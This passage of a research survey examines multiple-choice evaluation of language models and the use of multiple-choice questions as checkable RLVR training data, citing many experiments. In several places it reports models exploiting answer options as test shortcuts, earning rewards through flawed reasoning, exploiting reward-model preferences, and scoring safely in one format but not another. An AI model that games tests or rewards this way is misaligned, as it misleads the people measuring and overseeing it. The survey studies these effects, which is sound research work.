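| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version with ten options) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |

These numbers show that the right options differ systematically from the wrong ones, but not that a model uses the difference when it also has the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does. The paper compared ten models on questions with and without such shortcuts and, after correcting for the strategies behind options-only success, found similar or mixed accuracy.

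### Eliminating options and working backwards

A model that sees the options along with the question can also work backwards. Suppose a question asks which number x satisfies x³ − 4x = 15 and lists 2, 3, 4 and 5. Instead of solving the cubic equation, the model can try each number and stop at 3, since 27 − 12 = 15. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, note that models were found using this "plug-and-chug" tactic on an earlier test of economic reasoning.

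In their own experiment, they ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including versions of the same questions with and without options, to measure how much the options help in total. All models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when given the options before reasoning than when given none. Lucky guesses account for some of this gain. A model that solves half the questions without options and guesses among four options on the rest would score 50 + 0.25 × 50 = 62.5 percent. Nearly every model scored higher with options than its score without them, adjusted for guessing in this way.

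Raman and colleagues found that a reasoning model worked out an answer and then took the closest option in only about 23 percent of the cases where it was right with the options and wrong without them. The other cases probably include elimination and working backwards, but the experiment doesn't give a separate figure for either.

Both tactics depend on the right answer being in the list. Raman and colleagues therefore put "No other option is correct" into every question. In four-option questions, it replaced the right answer a quarter of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. When models reasoned first without the options and then again with this list, most scored 2 to 15 points lower than with the ordinary list. DeepSeek R1 70B chose the new option in only 58 percent of the cases where it was right. The model rarely chose it when it was wrong, so the option wasn't just an attractive distractor.

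For models that search before they answer, the options may matter only when the model gives its final answer. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, studied three agents that answer questions about videos by requesting clips or descriptions over several steps. They recorded each agent's search without options, then replayed it and revealed the options only for the final answer. Across six benchmarks, the agents scored between 3.4 points lower and 1.3 points higher than when they had the options from the start. The options evidently did little to guide the search, though they may have helped the agents turn their notes into an answer.

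Listing options can also hurt performance. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed the options from HiToM, a test of reasoning about what other people believe, and reasoning models improved substantially. When the options were listed, these models had often looked for reasons to justify a choice instead of following the story step by step. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.7 to 51.0 percent when the options were removed.

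### When no listed answer is right

A list may contain no right answer at all, as when a search tool retrieves the wrong candidates. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, deleted the right option from each and let the model answer "ABSTAIN". The prompt said to abstain if no option was valid, and that a right answer earned 4 points, a wrong one cost 1 and abstaining earned 0. These are percentages:

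| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Picked a wrong option after the deletion | Same, on questions it had reliably solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

The last column covers only questions the model had answered correctly in every run of the original test, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain those errors. Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same original accuracy as Gemini 3.0 Flash but picked a wrong option about twice as often. The problem may be worse outside mathematics. On a small set of MMLU questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option in 42.2 percent of the cases it had reliably solved. Some of the remaining options may have been defensible, although Kim and Jung tried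 to filter out such questions.

Error rates hardly changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, which suggests that the wrong picks weren't calculated guesses. A right answer earned 4 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 11 percent with a half-point penalty, 20 percent with a 1-point penalty and 33 percent with a 2-point penalty. A model that guessed on this basis would abstain more as the penalty rose. Changing the instruction had a much larger effect. Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2 percent of its reliably solved questions when the prompt only described the penalty, and on 9.1 percent when the prompt also mentioned that there might be no valid option.

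### Asking the same questions openly

Chandak and colleagues propose grading open answers by a method they call answer matching. The model gets only the question and writes a reply, and a second model checks whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. This is easier than judging correctness without a reference answer, because the second model doesn't need to know the subject. When they asked the questions in GPQA Diamond (difficult graduate-level science) this way, scores fell by over 20 percent, the best model got 60 percent, and the ranking of models changed.

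To find out which format is closer to the truth, they first used competition mathematics, where a program can check open answers reliably. They compared each grading method with the program, question by question, using Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If half of all marks are "right", chance agreement is 50 percent. A π of .26 means that two graders agree on 63 percent of answers, and a π of .97 means they agree on 98.5 percent.

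| Method | π against the checking program |
| --- | --- |
| Text scoring of the options | .07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | .26 |
| Each option judged separately as true or false | .43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grading without a reference answer | .72 |
| A 1.7-billion-parameter model matching against the reference | .97 |

In 85 percent of the disagreements between multiple choice and the program, the model picked the right option but could not write a correct answer. Judging options separately gave about the same overall accuracy as answer matching (50 versus 52 percent) but credited the model on different questions, so a plausible score doesn't guarantee that a method measures the right thing.

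For questions answered in words, Chandak and colleagues had people grade 800 responses from four models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Several models that compared responses with a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as two humans agreed with each other. Agreement was lower for models grading without a reference, and lower still for multiple choice. The human graders also used the reference answer, much as the matching models did, which probably favors answer matching somewhat. The result shows that a model can compare two answers about as well as a person can, but not whether the reference is right.

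The size of the gap depends heavily on how strictly one grades. Piercy and colleagues gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the same videos with and without options. Two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated each open answer from 0 to 100, and only a rating of at least 80 counted as correct. In another version, a model picked the listed option closest to the open answer. These are accuracies in percent:

| Benchmark | Options listed | Open, Claude grading | Open, GPT grading | Open, matched to the nearest option |
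| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EgoSchema | 80.6 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 73.9 |
| NExT-QA | 86.7 | 63.2 | 54.0 | 77.1 |
| LVBench | 84.1 | 63.8 | 56.0 | 67.7 |
| Perception Test | 82.6 | 65.6 | 64.5 | 69.8 |
| QBench-Video | 74.7 | 64.2 | 60.3 | 66.2 |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 49.3 |

On EgoSchema, the gap is 58 points with the Claude grader and 7 points with matching. The average rating was 58 out of 100, so many answers were probably partly right and close enough to identify the correct option. A large gap can therefore come from vague answers or strict grading as well as help from the options. Scores were still higher with listed options than with any open version on all six benchmarks.

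### Revising an answer in each format

Rahmani and colleagues' experiment with five rounds of self-correction shows how the formats differ when a model gets a second chance. Their six models ranged from SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, to Gemini 2.0 Flash. One task, DisambiguationQA, asks whom a pronoun refers to, or whether the sentence is ambiguous. The other, TinyTruthfulQA, asks questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Averaging Rahmani and colleagues' figures over the six models, with the plainest prompt, gives these accuracies in percent:

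| Task and format | First answer | After one revision | After five revisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pronouns, written answer | 21.3 | 22.2 | 21.7 |
| Pronouns, listed options | 36.5 | 35.3 | 38.2 |
| Misconceptions, written answer | 73.3 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Misconceptions, listed options | 57.5 | 59.5 | 61.9 |

The averages change little because corrections and new errors nearly cancel out in the written answers. Drift is clearest in Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy on written answers about misconceptions fell from 81.1 to 68.4 percent over the five rounds. On the same task, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy when choosing from a list rose from 52.6 to 64.2 percent, so a model can sometimes correct a wrong first choice.

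One question asks which church all Mexicans belong to, and the right answer is that there is no such church. Without listed options, Llama first answered "The Roman Catholic Church" and withdrew it in the next round. With options, it switched from one wrong answer to another, that 95 percent of Mexicans are Catholics, and kept that answer for four rounds before choosing the right one. Rahmani and colleagues call this "logit inertia", meaning that the right option starts with too low a probability to catch up. This explanation is a guess, because they read the models' written answers and did not measure logits.

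### What a model chooses and what it writes

The same experiment shows that a model's choices can be a poor guide to what it will write. On the misconception questions, SmolLM2 initially wrote a truthful answer 51.6 percent of the time but chose the truthful option only 13.7 percent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the truthful option slightly more often than it wrote a truthful answer, at 87.4 percent compared with 81.1 percent. Different graders scored the two formats, but that is unlikely to explain SmolLM2's 38-point gap.

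Question format matters for tests of safety and values. In *Fake Alignment* (2023), Wang, Teng and colleagues compared open and multiple-choice safety questions and found that models could reply safely to open questions but still do badly when they had to pick the safe option. They attributed this to the models having learned what a safe reply sounds like without a grasp of safety that carried over to another format.

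The opposite error is also possible, because the option that a test's writers approve of may stand out from the others, and a model could then choose it without being inclined to act that way. For example, the small classifier got 83 percent on the two-option version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. A good score on such a test is weak evidence about what a model will write to a user.

Giving the model its own written answer doesn't remove the disagreement. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested this with questions about images, where the model only had to find the option that matched its answer. Its choices still varied with the prompt format, which suggests that selecting an option adds its own errors.

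Questions about values also raise a problem with the answer key. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) point out in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that a single correct answer suits facts better than morals or culture. They cite a study in which, even on everyday common-sense questions, people rated one of the supposedly wrong options most plausible more than 20 percent of the time.

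### The case for keeping the options

The main argument for multiple choice is that a program can score it without making a judgment. The two graders of the video answers differed by more than nine points on NExT-QA, which can't happen when the answer is a letter. Many questions also make no sense without their options. When Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that were specific enough to ask openly and had a single answer, they discarded more than half, and the rest were skewed toward science and mathematics. Some real tasks are also choices, such as ranking search results or picking the better of two drafts.

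Cost is now a weaker argument for multiple choice. Across 17 models, Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with a large matching model. Models wrote longer replies when given options, often solving the problem first and then checking each option if their own answer wasn't listed.

The usual proposal for narrowing the gap is to write better distractors, and this works in individual cases. One ARC question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. After the 2025 study of reasoning models replaced the car engine with a gas stove, Gemini picked the glass bottle, which is wrong.

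Results for whole benchmarks are less encouraging. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, partly to make guessing harder. Raman and colleagues compared it with MMLU using the score (k × accuracy − 1) / (k − 1) for k options, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. When shown only the options, most of their models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but the two Mistral models scored higher. On this scale, Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier scores .19 on MMLU and .34 on MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the higher score comes from the extra distractors, which a language model wrote.

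Ovcharov tried to repair the Ukrainian exam in two ways. The first was to delete every question that Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered without its text in at least five of eight orderings. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4 percent from the options alone, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5 percent. The second was to rewrite the distractors, which lowered the options-only score to 16.8 percent. That is below chance, so the options still contained a clue, and a model could score higher by avoiding whatever looked right. LEXam, a set of German and Swiss-style law questions, had no such clue because its options only point to numbered statements in the question ("i and iii").

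Delaying the options seems more promising than rewriting them. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores tracked open-ended performance well as long as models finished reasoning before they saw the options. In a position paper, Balepur and colleagues also recommend penalties for wrong answers, short written justifications and the checklists that professional exam writers use. Errors in answer keys deserve attention too. Piercy and colleagues had people recheck LVBench, a widely used set of questions about long videos, and corrected 20.5 percent of its answer key.

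### Why logit calibration leaves these effects in place

Logit calibration divides out the letter prior but leaves the content term, which includes the clues in the options. Suppose a model is given only the options for the question about people under 14. Because "minor everyday transactions" sounds like the Civil Code, the model's content term is .60 for that option and .20, .10 and .10 for the others. If the model also favors the letter A, calibration can remove that preference perfectly, but the content terms don't change, so the model still picks the right option.

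Ovcharov's results show this separation in real models. If the content of the options doesn't affect a model's answers, its probabilities of answering A, B, C and D stay the same wherever the right answer is placed, and they add up to one. Its average accuracy over all four positions is therefore exactly 25 percent, however strongly it prefers one letter, and any accuracy above that comes from content. Llama 3.1 8B answered A to 92 percent of the questions. That preference alone gives 28.7 percent accuracy on this answer key, so the model's score of 29.2 percent is little evidence that it used the options. GPT-5.6 was still 26.5 points above chance after Ovcharov subtracted the effect of its position preference.

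Calibration also cannot help when the right answer is missing from the list. The program rescales the corrected probabilities so that the listed options add up to one, and a wrong option still ranks first. The model can choose "none of these" only if that option is listed, and it may not choose it even then.

Other corrections to the logits can affect the content term. BUZZY subtracts part of the scores a model gives without the image, which somewhat reduces the model's preference for options that merely sound plausible. Roh and colleagues found that it raised GLM-4.6V-Flash's score from 79.3 to 82.5 percent on MMBench, which rotates the options to control for position. For text questions, one could subtract the scores the model gives without the question, but that would also penalize real knowledge, such as knowing that rabbits don't eat mice.

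## Multiple-choice versions of open tasks as training data

When the options in a multiple-choice question give away the answer, they inflate a model's test score. Training on such questions has a lasting effect, because the model gets better at whatever method led it to the right letter, even if its reasoning was unsound. Some developers therefore keep multiple-choice questions out of their training data. Others now write hundreds of thousands of them, because a program can grade the answers, which it can't do for essays.

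### Why training needs checkable answers

In RLVR, a program checks only the result of each attempt. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with an answer key, and for programming, it runs the code on test cases. But training makes the entire successful attempt more likely, including its reasoning.

A model learns from a problem only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) call such problems "effective" in *Golden Goose*. They found that only about 25 percent of the 136,000 training problems for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model, were still effective after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RLVR.

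Fresh problems are scarce because few texts come with an answer that a program can check. Dataset builders usually throw out proofs, textbook explanations and programming problems without tests. In rStar-Coder, a collection of synthetic programming problems, only 380,000 of 1,656,000 problems have test cases.

Developers can also use a reward model, which scores free text without an answer key. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists three drawbacks: a reward model needs a lot of labeled data, the model in training can learn to exploit its superficial preferences, and developers have to run a second model.

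### Masking a step in a worked solution

Golden Goose turns text that no program can grade into questions that any program can:

1. GPT-5 reads a problem with its written solution and picks several consecutive steps that matter to the argument.
2. It cuts these steps out and leaves a mask in their place. The removed text becomes the right answer.
3. It writes distractors that resemble the removed text in style and length but are wrong.
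4. A program shuffles the options and gives them letters.
5. The model in training sees the problem, the solution with its gap and the options. It reasons and names a letter, which the program checks.

One of the source problems asks why adding ammonia to a copper sulfate solution produces a dark blue liquid and a precipitate. A full explanation takes several equations and some prose, so no simple rule can grade it. In the masked step, ammonia reacts with water to form ammonium and hydroxide. In one distractor, ammonia reacts with hydroxide instead, and in another it gives off an electron.

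The result is a cloze test with listed candidates, like ClozeGER's. A ClozeGER context can contain errors that all the transcripts share. The context here comes from a solution that someone presented as correct, though some of the forum solutions are incomplete.

Lu and colleagues found GPT-5's questions good enough to use without further checks when the source was a worked solution, but one of their examples suggests that a check would help. The question is about allocating memory for an array of five integers in C. The correct option allocates five times the size of an integer, and one distractor allocates five times the size of a pointer. On ordinary computers, a pointer is at least as large as an integer, so the distractor also works, and a model that chose it would get no reward for working code.

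The full set has more than 700,000 questions from a mathematics forum, rStar-Coder and university textbooks. About 70 percent of them, or more than 450,000, were effective for ProRL-1.5B-v2. This is about 13 times as many effective problems as remained in the existing data.

### Open blanks, three options and nine options

Lu and colleagues also tried the mathematics questions without options. The model had to write the missing steps, and another model judged them. On over 83 percent of the questions, all 16 attempts by ProRL-1.5B-v2 scored zero, mainly because the model ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from scratch. The failure therefore reflects how this heavily trained model follows instructions more than a problem with fill-in tasks in general. A model that followed instructions better might learn from the open version.

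With three options, most questions were too easy. The model often eliminated the two distractors by finding flaws in them instead of working out the missing steps, much as fully trained models do on tests. With nine options, eliminating the distractors took more than the permitted reply length, and over 70 percent of the questions were effective.

However, mixed results don't prove that the model was reasoning. A model that chose at random among nine options would get at least one of 16 attempts right on 85 percent of the questions, and practically never all 16. Most questions would therefore count as effective even if the model learned nothing from them. The three-option result is more informative, because a model guessing among three options would also almost never get all 16 attempts right. Scores after training are needed to show whether the nine-option questions teach the model anything.

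### What models learned from the masked questions

Lu and colleagues continued training ProRL-1.5B-v2 for about 1,100 GPU-hours, either on the old data alone or with the new questions added. Training on the old data alone raised its scores by 0.63 points in mathematics, 0.95 in programming and 0.13 in science. With the new questions, the gains were 2.71, 2.12 and 3.48 points respectively.

They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which stopped improving on the old data after about 300 steps. Both continuations in this table start from step 333, and the scores are percentages:

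| Training | Mathematics (six tests) | Programming (six tests) | Science (GPQA Diamond) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.2 | 42.6 | 60.3 |
| Old data, 333 steps | 71.7 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| Old data, 156 more steps | 70.4 | 53.9 | 62.9 |
| Old data and new questions, 270 more steps | 73.8 | 55.7 | 66.8 |

The smaller model gained the most on science, but this is weak evidence that the skill carries over to other formats. GPQA Diamond is itself a four-option test, so practice with options may have helped. It also has only 198 questions, so the 3.48-point gain amounts to about seven questions. The mathematics and programming gains are smaller, but those tests require a written answer or a working program, so these gains show that training on multiple-choice questions can improve a model's performance on open tasks.

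It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the format, since the new questions also brought new material. Lu and colleagues compared them with RLVE, a set of automatically generated puzzles with checkable answers, using the same amount of computation. RLVE was highly effective in mathematics but raised the science score by only 0.62 points. Any new supply of problems may help a model improve again after it has stopped learning from its old ones, and the multiple-choice version provides new problems in subjects where nobody knows how to generate them by rule.

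### Asking which of two replies is better

Golden Goose needs a text that contains a right answer, and a request for a poem or advice has none. For such requests, Zhang, Ding and colleagues start from preference data, in which each prompt comes with two replies and a label for the better one. Their method, VMR-RLVR, presents the replies as A and B in random order. The model reasons about which is better and gives a letter, and it receives the reward if the letter matches the label.

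The program can verify only that the model's answer matches the label, so if the label is wrong or subjective, the reward is too. Random guessing between two options also earns the reward half the time.

They built about 20,000 such questions and removed those that the model already answered correctly more than 85 percent of the time. They first trained on these questions alone, and the replies stayed much shorter than under reward-model training. This is partly because length was measured on the training prompts, where a choice between A and B needs only a letter. But a model trained only on such questions may also answer ordinary requests too briefly. So they added about 1,000 open prompts on which a reward model scored full replies, and gave that part of the training a weight of 0.1.

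They compared the mixture with ordinary reward-model training on the same number of samples. The scores are averages over seven tests of chat, creative writing and instruction following:

| Model | Untrained | Reward-model training | VMR-RLVR | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14B reasoning model, prompts from the preference data | 32.66 | 33.85 | 35.60 | +1.75 |
| 14B reasoning model, more varied prompts | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 | +3.29 |
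| 8B reasoning model, more varied prompts | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 | +2.30 |
| 14B model without built-in reasoning, more varied prompts | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 | +0.50 |

The gain of 3.29 points is the best of the four results, but it is an average over tests with different scales, one scored out of 10 and others in percent. Nearly half of the gain comes from AlpacaEval, where a model judges which of two replies is better and the score rose from 28.8 to 39.4. Length alone probably doesn't explain the higher score, because the replies were about as long as those of the model trained with a reward model.

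The researchers also trained the 14B model directly on the same preference pairs with DPO, which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. This model scored only 33.77 points, so the preference labels alone were not enough to produce the gain, and reasoning about the comparison seems to help. But the VMR-RLVR models were also trained on the extra 1,000 prompts with a reward model. A version trained on those prompts alone would show how much of the gain they account for.

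### Does checkable training improve open answers?

A controlled study gives reason for caution. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in runs of 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both measure how often a judge prefers the model's open-ended replies to another model's. All numbers are percentages.

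| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (written answers) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked against a key | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects, checked against a key | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Half mathematics with a key, half chat with a reward model | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

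Training on checkable answers improved conversation, but much less than training with a reward model on chat prompts did. Using 46 times as many checkable questions didn't close the gap, and the resulting model scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Training on the chat prompts improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did.

These checkable questions asked for facts and solutions, whereas VMR-RLVR's ask for a judgment of a reply's quality, which is closer to what a conversation test measures. Yin and colleagues' result therefore doesn't refute VMR-RLVR, but it suggests that the reward-model training in VMR-RLVR's mixture may matter more than its small weight implies.

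Reward-model training hardly changed the 8B model in Zhang, Ding and colleagues' experiment (from 28.95 to 28.99), but it produced very large gains for Yin and colleagues. The two groups used different starting models and reward models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, reward-model training that worked as well as it did for Yin and colleagues would be a harder baseline for VMR-RLVR to beat.

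### Rewards earned by wrong reasoning

The program in RLVR sees only the letter, so it also rewards a model that reasoned badly and chose well. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* calls this a spurious reward and splits the chance of a reward into two parts:

P(reward) = P(right letter | sound reasoning) × P(sound reasoning) + P(right letter | flawed reasoning) × P(flawed reasoning)

The second product is the rate of spurious rewards. Its first factor depends on the options:

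P(right letter | flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ) × s + λ / n

Here n is the number of options, and λ is the share of flawed attempts that end in a random guess. The other flawed attempts lean toward some option, and s is the share of these that lean toward the right one. Weak distractors make s large, because even flawed reasoning can rule them out. Strong distractors match common mistakes, so flawed reasoning leads to them and s is small.

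Suppose 40 percent of a model's attempts contain flawed reasoning and half of those end in a guess. Take s as .6 for weak distractors and .2 for strong ones. These figures are invented, and the results are shares of all attempts:

| Options | Weak distractors (s = .6) | Strong distractors (s = .2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | .40 × (.30 + .25) = .22 | .40 × (.10 + .25) = .14 |
| 10 | .40 × (.30 + .05) = .14 | .40 × (.10 + .05) = .06 |

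In this example, two options with a strong distractor work as well as ten options with weak ones. A developer can lower the rate by adding options or by using stronger distractors, and doing both lowers it further.

The paper also measured how often responses earned a spurious reward. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged whether the reasoning in each sampled response was sound, and people verified its judgments. The rate was 24.1 percent with two options and 9.5 percent with ten. If guessing had been the only cause, the rate would have fallen to a fifth of its two-option value, but it fell only to about two fifths.

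If only n changed between the two measurements, the formula implies that random guesses made up about 36 percent of all responses. They accounted for about 18 points of the 24.1 percent with two options and under 4 points of the 9.5 percent with ten. The other 6 points or so come from flawed reasoning that favored the correct option, which adding more options of the same quality wouldn't reduce. The assumption can't be exactly true, since extra distractors also change how the model reasons, but the estimate shows why distractor quality matters more once the list is long.

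### How many options to train on

The same paper trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B with GRPO on about 8,000 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. It also made versions with two, four, six and eight options by deleting distractors at random. Every trained model then took the same kind of test at each length. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen, 2-option test | Qwen, 10-option test |
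| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80.3 | 52.4 | 77.6 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 56.2 | 72.2 | 48.6 |
| 6 | 79.6 | 57.9 | 71.2 | 49.7 |
| 8 | 76.8 | 58.2 | 67.7 | 48.4 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 58.6 | 68.7 | 50.1 |

Models did best when the training questions had about as many options as the test. Two-option training gave the best scores on the two-option test and the worst on the ten-option test. The pattern held in a 14-billion-parameter model, where ten-option training raised the ten-option test score from 62.6 to 67.9 and two-option training raised it only to 62.9. Two-option training transfers poorly partly because the models keep favoring A and B when there are more options.

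Averaged over all five tests, the number of training options made little difference, except that Llama did clearly worse after two-option training. The paper concludes that others have overestimated the importance of the number of options. Mixing questions of different lengths worked nearly as well as the best single length, which is useful if the developer doesn't know what questions the model will face.

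Lu and colleagues' preference for nine options seems to contradict this, but the two groups measured different things. Lu and colleagues counted how many questions gave mixed results for one heavily trained model, and didn't compare models trained on three-option and nine-option questions. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* did train models on each number of options, but tested them only on multiple-choice questions in that experiment. Neither result shows how the number of options affects a model that will later write its answers freely, as Golden Goose intends.

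For a developer with that goal, the case for long lists is stronger, because there is no test length to match and the lower rate of spurious rewards applies whatever the test looks like. Long lists also take little effort to make if a model writes the distractors. When the researchers had Llama extend its own two-option questions to ten options, its score on the ten-option test rose from 52.4 to 56.1, though training on the original ten options gave 58.6. Qwen's score recovered completely, from 46.7 to 50.7.

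### How strong the distractors should be

To measure a distractor's strength, the same study has a model answer each question eight times and counts what share of the wrong answers go to that distractor. It then trained models on two-option questions that kept only the weakest distractor, a random one or the strongest, and tested them on ten options:

| Distractors kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
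| --- | --- | --- |
| The weakest | 49.4 | 39.9 |
| One at random | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| The strongest | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| All nine | 58.6 | 50.1 |

Weak distractors clearly harm training. Models trained on them soon got many questions right in every attempt, and their answers became shorter, which suggests that they had stopped reasoning in detail. The benefit of the strongest distractor is much less clear, since it beat a random one by less than a point. Using all nine distractors was better by 3 to 5 points. Some of that advantage comes from matching the test, but the experiment does not show that one excellent distractor can replace a long list.

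The paper's method for improving distractors, Iterative Distractor Curation, keeps the number of options and replaces the ones that don't work:

1. The model in training answers the question several times. A distractor that it never chooses counts as ineffective.
2. Another model writes replacements, and those that attract at least one wrong answer stay.
3. Once all places are filled, the program tries to replace the weakest distractor with a stronger one.
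4. After seven rounds, it keeps the full set of options on which the model did worst.

A distractor may mislead a model because it is also a correct answer. Among the replacement options for 5,000 medical exam questions, 652 meant the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" where the key had "vitamin B1". A model checks for these synonyms and rejects them, so the remaining error rate depends on how many it misses.

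With the improved distractors, the rate of spurious rewards on the medical questions fell from 26 to 11 percent. The procedure took about 1.5 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training. The distractors also didn't have to come from a stronger model. Llama averaged 52.5 percent on five medical tests with its own distractors and 51.9 percent with distractors written by Qwen2.5-32B.

### Dropping or converting the questions

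Several developers keep multiple-choice questions out of their RLVR data. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions because a model can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. It also had a model guess each remaining answer without reasoning and removed the question if any of eight guesses was right. This filter alone would remove most multiple-choice questions, since random guessing gets a four-option question right within eight tries 90 percent of the time, and a ten-option question 57 percent of the time. According to *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, the developers of Seed-Thinking-v1.5 also discard multiple-choice questions or convert them into open ones.

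In *FEVO*, a project to train a model for finance, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite multiple-choice exam questions as open ones. Each new question uses one of the original options, so one exam question can yield several training questions. They kept only the questions that made a single clear request, had a solution, included all the necessary context and had an answer that a program could easily compare. About 32,000 questions remained.

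Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, just delete the options. They discard questions that make no sense without them, such as one asking which of the following ways can be used to file taxes, and keep only questions with answers of at most ten words. They are also among the few who compared the formats. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters averaged 55.7 percent on seven tests after training on a mixture of open and multiple-choice questions, and 56.9 percent after training on open questions alone. Training on open questions alone gained 2.3 points in mathematics and 0.8 points outside it.

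A gain of 1.2 points is small, since one of the seven tests has 40 questions and a single answer there moves the average by 0.36 points. Akter and colleagues kept the multiple-choice format for about half of the 589,000 questions in their collection.

In their tests of single datasets, training only on MMLU's training questions lowered the same model's score on MATH-500, which requires written answers, from 48.3 to 22.0 percent. Training only on a second multiple-choice set, written by language models, raised the score from 48.3 to 54.2 percent. The multiple-choice format alone therefore can't explain the drop, and the content of the questions must matter too.

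Conversion also introduces grading errors. A program that compares text will reject a correct answer in unexpected words, so the developer removes some undeserved rewards but adds some undeserved zeros. Akter and colleagues suspect that this happened even when models were given options. Models averaged 54.5 percent when they gave only the letter and 53.3 percent when they also had to give the full text, perhaps because the program penalized right choices with slightly different wording.

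*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* compared conversion with improved distractors, using the four-option medical questions as training data. The numbers are average accuracies on five medical tests, in percent:

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.4 | 48.6 |
| Original multiple choice | 40.9 | 49.5 |
| Options deleted | 40.8 | 50.5 |
| Options deleted, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.9 | 50.9 |
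| Rewritten as open questions by a model | 40.4 | 50.5 |
| Multiple choice with improved distractors | 42.6 | 51.9 |

Training on the converted questions improved Llama's score by about a point over training on the originals and didn't help Qwen. Improving the distractors added 1.0 to 1.7 points over the best conversion for both models. The paper's headline gains of more than 3 points are relative to the untrained models. Its repeated runs are inconclusive because they may have used the wrong baseline. The averages it reports there for training on the original questions, 39.3 and 48.6 percent, almost exactly match those of the untrained models in the main comparison.

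Four of the five tests are multiple choice, which favors the multiple-choice versions. On the fifth, PubMedQA, which asks for a short answer, Llama did slightly worse with improved distractors (77.6 percent) than with any conversion (78.3 to 78.8), while Qwen did better with them (74.0 against 71.2 to 72.9).

The two practices mostly suit different tasks. If a question has a short, definite answer, as most mathematics problems do, a developer can delete the options with little loss and prevent guessing among them. A proof, a textbook explanation or a judgment about two essays has no such answer, so without multiple choice a developer must use a reward model or leave the task out of training. Kimi Team dropped proofs, and Golden Goose recovers part of their content.

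### What shuffling the options does, and what it leaves

Golden Goose and VMR-RLVR both shuffle the options. Otherwise, the model could earn rewards from their order alone, as it could by always answering A in ClozeGER's ranked lists. After shuffling, always answering A is correct no more often than random guessing, which is 11 percent of the time with nine options and 50 percent with two.

However, a letter preference that the model already has may survive shuffling. Shuffling makes the preference useless on average but doesn't train the model to give the same answer in every order, which the permutation-aware training proposed by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues is meant to do. In VMR-RLVR, a developer could show each pair in both orders and reward the model only if it chose the correct reply both times. Random guessing would then succeed a quarter of the time instead of half, and always answering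 A would never succeed. This would double the computation for each pair.

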